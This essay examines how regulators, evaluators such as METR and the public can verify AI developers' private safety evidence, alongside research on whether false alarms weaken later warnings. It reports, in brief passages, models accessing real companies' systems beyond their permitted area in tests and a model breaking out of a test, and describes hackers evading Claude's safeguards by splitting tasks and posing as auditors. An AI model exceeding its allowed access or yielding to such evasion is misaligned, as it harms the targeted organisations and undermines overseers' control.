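In August, Anthropic's public wording made its secret evidence look less alarming than it was, although sceptics usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating such evidence. An outsider could not have predicted this from the company's motives alone, because it had reasons both to exaggerate and to understate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that it was preparing to sell shares, and investors like rapid progress. But a company that admits to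 crossing its own warning threshold invites demands that it slow down.

### Paid by donors, admitted by the company

METR accepts no compensation for its assessments and is funded by donations. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Anthropic therefore cannot threaten to withhold a fee, but it can end METR's access. METR pointed out that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. AI developers also let METR use their models for free, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

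So far, METR does not seem to have lost its place because of its criticism. Five months after the harsh review of May, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that six people received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

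That was a real improvement on the earlier terms, which let Anthropic block the whole review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under those earlier terms, and Anthropic did not block or redact any of it. But an assessor who knows that a company could block a review may write it differently, even if the company never does.

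Anthropic still controls what METR examines. The November assessment was going to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. METR had not reached a conclusion, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, but the company had the underlying figures and could have guessed what METR would find. Readers know about the change only because METR disclosed it.

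Staff can also move between the two organisations. One member of the METR team discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Such conflicts will be hard to avoid, because few people understand how companies train these models, and AI companies want to hire those who do.

METR's surprise at its own result is mildly reassuring about its competence. Mowshowitz wrote that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. He was less impressed by the surprise itself, because he thought the trend was already obvious.

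### More people who know the secret

Each assessor given access adds to the risk of a leak, as the DNS case showed in 2008. METR's confidentiality policy has six levels. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, somebody stole a digital key and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit for public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

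An AI company that shared less because of these incidents could still leak the evidence itself. Anthropic has had its own leaks, including the draft announcement of Mythos. Six people with company computers are also few compared with the thousands of employees who already work there.

### What a verdict is worth without its evidence

In October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. A reader who saw only those four verdicts could not tell whether METR was a careful assessor examining fairly safe models or a lenient one that always agrees. Readers can tell the difference from METR's published reasons, which show that it rejected a survey, found a miscounted answer and objected to a misleading phrase. A lenient assessor would have had little reason to do this.

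Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a similar argument in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepted that outside scientists would have to trust assessors not to lie, but she did not want them to have to trust assessors' judgement on difficult scientific questions as well. If assessors publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which assessors are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Developers could also learn from each other's safety work, which they rarely share privately.

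Six weeks later, her own organisation, METR, published a report that left out most of its best evidence. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The published numbers help show how much they have to rely on it. The benchmark analyses alone are consistent with an acceleration of 1.1, which would hardly be worth reporting. After also seeing the private evidence, most of the team settled on about 2 but still considered 1.3 unsurprising, so even they remained uncertain.

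METR also disclosed that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might have read it differently, just as members of the American biosecurity board drew opposite conclusions from the same bird flu manuscript.

Such a verdict is still useful to readers. Before November, the claim that AI was greatly accelerating Anthropic's research came mainly from Anthropic and its employees. Now an organisation that does not profit from it has seen the internal data and broadly supports the claim, giving a range wide enough to be believable.

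### Proposals for professional auditors

Some people want to turn these voluntary arrangements into a profession. AVERI, a non-profit founded by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, has proposed graded "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest level, auditors would examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they would check a company continuously, with methods designed to work even if it tried to deceive them. Readers could then judge from the level how much an auditor could have noticed. METR's 2025 pilot, with its checklist and single interview, would belong near the bottom.

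Common standards could also help prevent the rival panels that one of Kaminsky's readers predicted. If an independent body decided who counts as a qualified auditor, a company could not get the same credibility from a panel of friends. Anthropic currently chooses its own evaluators. It is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine.

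Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. An auditor needs a definite claim to check, and she finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather outsiders investigate the way scientists do, by forming their own hypotheses and producing new evidence.

The August report contained claims of both kinds. The claim "not yet by a factor of 2" was definite enough for METR to compare with the private figures, and an auditor with a checklist could have done the same. No accepted method exists for measuring whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low", so even an accredited auditor would not know how to check that claim.

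Financial auditors also give verdicts without publishing most of their evidence. Investors generally accept those verdicts because accountants have agreed on how to measure profit and because a bad audit can end in a lawsuit. AI assessors have no comparable rules yet. Until they do, Anthropic could give a second assessor the same private evidence and have it reach a verdict before seeing METR's. If the two disagreed, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on the assessor, without Anthropic having to publish anything more.

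## What regulators can see of developers' private evidence

A regulator can fine a developer or stop it selling a product, while METR can only publish its opinion of the developer's evidence. But the regulator may know less about the model than METR does, because the developer usually decides what officials see.

A developer can mislead officials in either direction without forging documents. Suppose it runs 20 independent tests on a harmless model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will, and a developer that wants stricter rules can show officials only that result. If the model is dangerous and each test has a 70 per cent chance of detecting the danger, about six of the 20 will still miss it, and a developer that wants no rules can report just those six. To detect this kind of selective reporting, officials need a list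 of every test the developer ran.

### Reasons to overstate or understate a danger

A company may welcome rules that hurt its rivals more than itself. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from more scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to a news report quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that Anthropic and OpenAI would secure their own lead by persuading the White House to adopt tighter restrictions.

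A company can also gain by playing a danger down, since officials who see no hazard have no reason to delay its next product.

Overstating a danger can backfire. On 12 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's warning about Mythos, the Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that this took the models away from the public. The models were back by early July, but Fortune (2026) argued that the damage was permanent, because potential customers had seen that it might be unwise to rely on American models for anything essential. A columnist at Lawfare said Anthropic "needs to shut up about how dangerous its models are".

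Officials can therefore judge a claim partly by whom it would hurt. A warning about downloadable models mainly burdens competitors. A company that reports its own model breaking out of a test invites controls on itself, so its report is more credible.

### Biology findings in the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee about a secret finding. Some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply it. Amodei (2023) wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the systems of the time could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces unless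 developers added safeguards.

He described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He said that officials and researchers who had already heard more had all found the results "disquieting". His written testimony contains no scores and no comparison with people who had only a search engine.

Anthropic was sensible to withhold the steps. But the alarming part of the testimony was the forecast, and Anthropic could have supported it without revealing the steps by publishing how many it tested and what share of them each successive model completed. Senators could then have seen whether the forecast was based on a long trend or on two data points.

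Senators of both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Amodei asked them to require safety tests for all new, more powerful models before release, and said bad actors might repurpose open-source models, among other things. Such rules would have burdened Anthropic as well as its rivals, and he accepted that they might slow the whole industry substantially. He also warned that the science of testing AI was at an early stage, so even a senator who saw all the data might have struggled to judge it.

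Others soon cited the finding as evidence in their own arguments. *Propaganda or Science* reviewed the biological-risk citations in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. It rated Anthropic's statements as the best evidence among them, but objected that they relied on data "no one outside of Anthropic can even see". The other citations ultimately rested on a single experiment, which could not show how much the AI helped because it had no control group of people attempting the same task without AI.

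Later published work was less alarming. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the available studies, found many speculative or weak in method, and concluded that existing models did not pose an immediate risk. Nick Frosst, one of the team, co-founded Cohere, an AI company that would have to follow any new rules, so this review also came partly from people with a stake. The review doesn't contradict the testimony, since Amodei had also called the models of 2023 unreliable.

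Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) included a laboratory study that observed no uplift, meaning no measurable benefit from using the model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that weakened its own case, and doing so shows that it could report some biology results without endangering anyone.

In September 2026, shortly after Amodei's two to three years had passed, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its models. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* left out the word "possible" and reported that researchers had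 used the models to develop such weapons.

The report is evidence that people with dangerous aims are turning to AI. Amodei had predicted that a model would supply a step they could not have managed without it, and an attempt does not show that this happened.

### An espionage campaign without indicators

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) called the operation "a fundamental shift". The hackers had got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small tasks and pretending to carry out a security audit. A handful of the intrusions reached sensitive internal systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

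The Decoder reported that Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher AI regulation. Yann LeCun, still Meta's chief AI scientist, answered, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought companies like Anthropic were using dubious studies to get open-source models banned. David Sacks had made a similar accusation in October, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

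LeCun's theory only partly fits the case. The hackers had used a closed model and defeated its safeguards, which does not reflect well on closed models. But Anthropic noticed the campaign and cut it off because it runs Claude on its own systems, and nobody could do that with a model the hackers had downloaded. LeCun had an interest in the outcome too, since his employer, Meta, published open models.

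Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Reports on hacking usually list these so that other organisations can search their own networks for the same intruders. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," wrote Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Some critics called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

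Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had sharing agreements. That may have helped the recipients protect themselves, but outsiders who doubted the story had no more reason to believe it unless a recipient publicly confirmed it.

Publishing the indicators would have helped confirm that the campaign took place, but would not have shown how much of the work Claude did alone. Jen Easterly, the former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, asked which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, and where the model had invented things. Those are better questions for a legislator to ask, but answering them requires Anthropic's logs.

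Klein gave CyberScoop some of the answers, and they made the campaign sound less automatic. People had built the software that directed Claude, which he called the hardest part. An operator chose each target and reviewed Claude's results before the next stage. He estimated that without Claude, the same work would have taken a team of about ten. An official with access to the logs could check that estimate, which makes it more useful to a senator than the phrase "a fundamental shift".

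Governments do have an advantage in checking claims about who is to blame, because intelligence agencies can compare them with their own evidence. Klein's public reasons for blaming China included activity during office hours, none on weekends and a pause during a Chinese holiday, and he said he could not disclose everything.

### What members of Congress get by asking

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed real companies' systems during security tests. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, led a letter on 10 August asking for the logs. Anthropic replied two weeks later but did not provide them. Casar (2026) then listed the questions the company had not fully answered, including how often its models had acted outside their permitted area in the past year.

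Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Casar asked whether it could now affirm that there were no others. By the end of September, the company had reported four. Casar also objected that, without the logs, the company's assurance about the safeguards on its public products was "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate".

A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, but a single member can only publish a refusal and hope it embarrasses the company. OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident on 26 August, which made Anthropic's reticence harder to defend.

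The companies that tested Mythos under Project Glasswing are another source of evidence. They knew what it had found in their software, but Anthropic's confidentiality terms kept them from telling others. Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained about this restriction. In the letter reproduced in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he gave the example of a large hospital that learns of a flaw and cannot warn smaller hospitals with similar software. He wanted OpenAI to make sure that its own programme allowed such warnings.

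Anthropic loosened the terms in May. Quartz reported that partners could share tools and code as well as findings if they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* noted that community and regional banks outside the programme could now hear from those inside it. Gottheimer's office credited his letter for the change, but Tech Brew dated the letter to a Monday and the change to the week before, so Anthropic may have decided before he sent it.

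The new terms give regulators a second route to the evidence. A bank supervisor can now ask a bank what Mythos found, instead of relying on Anthropic's summary. The partners still choose whether to share, and a bank may be reluctant to tell its supervisor about vulnerabilities in its own software.

### California's duty to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) replaces some of these requests with legal duties. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

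| What the developer produces | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for managing catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed at least once a year |
| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use of models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
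| Report of a critical safety incident | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days |
| Unredacted originals of published documents | Nobody, but the developer must keep them | Five years |

A developer that never releases a model does not have to publish a summary for it. The state receives one, but the company writes it, and citizens cannot request it under California's public-records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made these internal assessments public. Legislators removed that requirement late in the process, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. An earlier draft described by the California Assembly would also have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing profession time to grow. The final law does not require them.

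The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but a developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The developer must also keep the unredacted originals, though this duty does not require it to show them to anyone, so the attorney general would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to read them.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that seriously raises the risk of catastrophe. A company might not have to report a model that broke into someone else's network if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one.

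SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether they exaggerate the risk or play it down, so a company that invented a dangerous finding could break the law. In Kartik's model of lying costs, a large enough penalty of this kind makes claims more honest. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest rules. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt, and the state would have to see the private evidence to prove that a statement was false.

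Regulators are most likely to get that evidence from employees. The law protects staff responsible for managing safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the law itself, and no contract can forbid them from doing so. An employee can tell officials which tests the company left out, which they could not learn from the summaries. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or disclosures to reporters.

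### New York

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an earlier, tougher version that would have required an independent auditor to check each large developer every year and given the state access to unredacted safety documents.

In March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought New York's RAISE Act closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, developers' reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services instead of the attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the required frameworks and public reports are identical to California's. But the new office can write further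 rules, so New York could ask for more detail later without passing another law.

In both states, officials can check whether a company follows its published framework only if the framework is specific enough for them to identify a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, so they could comply with their frameworks without taking that step.

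### Europe's power to demand and test

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must manage serious risks, and can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. As Stelling and colleagues explain, signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

Articles 91 and 92 of the Act also let the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. If that information is not enough, or if the AI Office suspects a serious risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use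 these powers since August 2026.

So a European official does not have to rely on the evidence a developer chooses to share, but must still know what to ask for and have staff who can interpret the answer. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market, so it is less certain to apply to a model that never leaves the laboratory. Confidentiality rules protect what officials receive, so the public may learn only that an investigation took place.

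### Tests by the British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute works by agreement with developers. It ran its own tests of Mythos, so it did not have to rely on Anthropic to choose which results it saw. But it can test only the model it receives, and a developer can decline to provide one.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with several leading developers in May 2026 to examine their models before release, according to EY. A presidential order the following month set up a broader voluntary review. PPC Land reported that the government would get 30 days with a model, down from 90 days in a draft that industry had resisted.

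The order stated that it did not create a licensing system. Export controls followed ten days later, and the Center for American Progress then called the reviews "voluntary" in name only and complained that the government was running them in "near-total secrecy". American officials may see as much as their British colleagues do, but the public has no published scores for judging whether the June controls were a reasonable response to something in Mythos or an overreaction to Anthropic's own warnings.

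### Auditors by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
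2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

The companies set no dates until 3 December, when they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first meeting of directors by that date. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. At the end of December, outsiders will at most be able to check whether each company says it has hired an auditor.

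The auditors' reports go to the company's directors, and neither officials nor the public get a copy under any of the four layers. Directors who learn of a danger can act on it faster than any regulator. But they answer to shareholders, who may lose money if the company delays a product.

The White House statement about the December meeting addressed the secret weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography. It said officials and companies agreed that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported. This wording doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a few systems, or a widespread one later. Officials who had heard more from the companies may know which was meant, but readers of the statement can't tell.

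In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had also drafted and been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would not require outside evaluators to have a licence. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording imprecise and promised to revise it. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. The court test would put the burden of proof on the government, which has less evidence than the developer, so it would work only if the government could first obtain the developer's data.

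### What each route lets an official check

| Route | What an official can verify | What the public then learns |
|---|---|---|
| Testimony and private briefings | Little, unless the company brings its data | A summary in general terms |
| Letter from a member of Congress | Whatever the company chooses to send | The questions, and which ones it avoided |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January | That the required documents exist and agree with each other | Frameworks, summaries and labelled redactions |
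| European AI Act | Documents on demand, and the model's behaviour in official tests | Possibly only the outcome |
| British institute | What the model can do in the institute's own tests | Success rates and their limits |
| American pre-release review | What the model can do within the review period | Very little so far |
| White House accord | That an auditor is in place | What the companies or the White House announce |

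These routes reveal different things, so a claim can pass through several of them unchecked. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A government institute that tested the model would have missed this, because its tests measure what a model can do, not how quickly the company is building the next one. California would have seen the private figure only if Anthropic had put it in a summary. An auditor under the accord might have found it and told the directors.

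The European AI Office could probably have demanded the number, but its officials would first have had to suspect that it existed. Employees already know which figures exist. California law protects employees who take such information to the state attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not list foreign regulators among the protected recipients. Employees therefore have no protected way under that law to tell the AI Office what to ask for, even though it has the strongest power to demand the information.

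## Whether false alarms make later warnings less believed

In 2008 Dan Kaminsky feared that one empty claim would discredit other researchers' warnings, and in 2026 critics accused Anthropic of crying wolf over Mythos. Researchers who study weather warnings have spent years testing whether false alarms make people less likely to believe later warnings. They can compare thousands of warnings with what happened next, which nobody can yet do for secret AI findings.

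### Tornado warnings and casualties

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which nobody observes a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in force. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where the share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance from the average).

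That is a large effect, but casualty records don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people directly, completing 804 telephone interviews within about a month of 17 storms or warnings. The odds that a person had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower for each additional ten percentage points in their county's share of false alarms. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried took part, and people over 65 were heavily over-represented.

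A larger project found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they had acted on a warning. People who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had.

This result does not rule out a cry-wolf effect. The average county in the surveys had a false-alarm share of about 87 per cent, and about three in ten participants lived where every tornado warning in five years had been false. The estimates were imprecise because so few counties had reliable warnings to compare against. Judging by the published significance levels, one pair of surveys is compatible with the odds of acting on a warning being anywhere from half to three times as high where every warning was false as where none was.

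Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities hit by the 2018 floods in Japan and found that places with more false alarms had more deaths and injuries. This gives some support to the original finding, but less than the sample size suggests. The researchers had false-alarm figures only for whole prefectures, so the 127 municipalities shared just four values. Any other difference between the four prefectures could have produced the same pattern.

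### What people count as a false alarm

People are poor at estimating how often warnings are false alarms. Participants in Lim's surveys estimated on average that 39 per cent were, less than half the true figure, and their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual rate in their own county. In Trainor's interviews, 65 per cent of participants rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most of their areas were false alarms.

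Part of the reason is that the National Weather Service issues tornado warnings through sirens, phones and television but has no routine way to tell people afterwards that no tornado came. People who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, so people may not notice when forecasters they trust issue many of them.

People also disagree about what "false alarm" means. When Trainor's team asked for a definition, 41 per cent described a reasonable forecast that did not come true, and 35 per cent described a warning issued without good cause. A few of the second group thought forecasters had lied. The same false alarm could therefore leave one person grateful and another angry. In Lim's surveys, 44 per cent said a false alarm would make them more critical of the next warning, but 58 per cent said it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions, so some people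 must have agreed with both statements.

Studies disagree partly because some measure the official record of false alarms and others measure what people remember. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought their warning system made many errors trusted the Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less willing to act on a hypothetical warning. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 people on the Japanese island of Kyushu. The share of false alarms people perceived was not significantly related to the actual share, but those who perceived a larger share were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among people who felt pleased or at ease when a flood did not come.

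Some people do not count a near miss, such as a tornado that weakens or changes direction, as a false alarm, because they can see the danger was real. But Sandman (2015), in *Warning, or False Alarm*, argues that safety professionals tend to treat a near miss as a warning while everybody else treats it as a false alarm. He suggests the difference depends on whether people already know the hazard often causes accidents. Most Americans know that tornadoes kill, but they have no comparable experience of dangerous AI models, so they may well take a quiet year after a warning as proof that there was little to fear.

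In Carnation, Washington, the siren for a nearby dam went off falsely eight times in four years, Nautilus reported. One resident said she would probably panic at the next alarm, then wait to find out whether it was real. "I just don't trust it anymore," she said. The siren still made her anxious, and she called it "a trigger".

### The cry-wolf effect in experiments

Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from that of other differences between two towns. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) gave 2,000 people in Britain 500 points, worth £5, in each of ten imaginary seasons. Participants would lose the points if the season was extreme. Before each season, they saw a forecast and said how much they would pay for full protection. The computer picked one of the ten seasons at random to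 determine their bonus.

The researchers assigned people in rotation to three forecasting systems. For nine seasons, one system was accurate, one raised too many alarms, and one missed too many extreme seasons. In the tenth season all three were accurate, but the participants did not know this.

| Earlier forecasts | Seasons with a false alarm | Seasons with a missed alarm | Points offered after a warning | Points offered after no warning |
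|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 13% | 13% | 330 | 170 |
| Too many alarms | 48% | 14% | 305 | 170 |
| Too few alarms | 13% | 47% | 349 | 202 |

False alarms had a small cry-wolf effect, reducing what people would pay after a warning by 25 points, or about 8 per cent. Warnings from the accurate system had come true about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the alarmist system. Someone who relied only on that experience and paid exactly the expected loss would have cut their offer from about 373 points to 211. Participants cut theirs far less, perhaps because each forecast also stated a probability, which they still considered.

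In an American experiment, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), reports that very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while slightly lowering the rate made no significant difference. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, people followed the advice less often when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms than when 29 of 45 were. Participants made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice when they were told the probability of a freeze.

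These results suggest that false alarms lower people's belief in later warnings more slowly than Bayes' rule would if people judged only by the warner's record. The results may not apply to a withheld AI finding, because a weather service doesn't profit from frightening forecasts and people hear its warnings dozens of times.

### Iraq's missing weapons

Governments have also asked the public to believe secret evidence. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs and said, "These are not assertions." One of his most alarming claims, that Iraq had mobile laboratories for germ weapons, relied heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany whom the CIA had not questioned itself.

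UN inspectors had made more than 400 inspections by mid-February and found no stocks of such weapons. But supporters of a war could answer that Iraq had hidden them well, and Powell had not said by what date anyone would know whether it had. The United States invaded in March. Its own search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had had no stockpiles, and a presidential commission wrote in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about the weapons.

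The doubt lasted for years. In August 2013 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support the principle of military action after a chemical attack near Damascus. He admitted that Iraq had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and he lost the vote 285 to 272. The following month, UN investigators confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Members of Parliament had other reasons to vote no, including doubts about what air strikes would achieve, so the vote does not measure how much credibility the government had lost over Iraq. But Cameron was trying to win the vote, so he had little reason to mention the damage unless he thought it was serious.

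### The warnings about Ukraine

In early 2022 the American government repeatedly warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. On 3 February it said that Russia was planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors playing mourners, as a pretext for war. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, asked the State Department's spokesman, Ned Price, for the evidence. Price replied that the government had declassified the information by announcing it. Lee compared the claim to a conspiracy theory and said he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, which the government had wrongly said existed before it invaded in 2003.

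Lee was right that announcing a claim is not evidence for it. But outsiders could check part of the wider warning against commercial satellite photographs of Russian troops and equipment near the border. The photographs could not show what Russia's president intended, and several European governments that saw the same build-up did not expect a full invasion.

Press reports, citing officials, named 16 February 2022 as a possible date for a Russian invasion of Ukraine. When the day passed without an attack, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry asked Western media for a schedule of the year's invasions so that she could plan her holiday. Russia invaded eight days later. The head of France's armed forces later acknowledged that the Americans had been right and his own country's analysts wrong. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and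 had to leave by road.

The invasion confirmed the main warning but not all the claims made with it. The staged film with the corpses never appeared, either because the announcement stopped it or because the plan was never far advanced. American officials had excellent information about Russia's plans but still misjudged how the invasion would go, expecting Kyiv to fall within days.

People could test the Ukraine warnings within weeks because officials had said what would happen and roughly when. A claim about hidden weapons could be tested only by searching the whole country. The mockery on 16 February also shows that naming a single day can make a true warning look false. Giving a period of several weeks, with a stated probability, would have been safer and still specific enough to be proved wrong.

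An AI company could likewise predict that by a given month, models anyone can download will pass a particular test of hacking skill. Predicting abilities is better than predicting disasters, because precautions can prevent a disaster and make a justified warning look like a false alarm. Antony Blinken, a later successor to Powell as secretary of state, faced this problem at the Security Council on 17 February 2022, when he said that if Russia did not invade Ukraine, the United States would be relieved that its predictions had been wrong.

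### What polls show about AI warnings

Americans remain worried about AI despite years of accusations of hype. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most respondents accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although respondents worried much more about people using AI to harm others. A poll covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) found that eight in ten wanted AI to stay under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

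These polls were taken after the GPT-2 and Mythos claims, so any false alarm in those cases did not stop most people from worrying. The polls do not show what the public would have thought without those claims. People can also worry about AI without trusting the companies. Some may fear it because they think its makers are dishonest, and others may believe in the danger after hearing about it from scientists.

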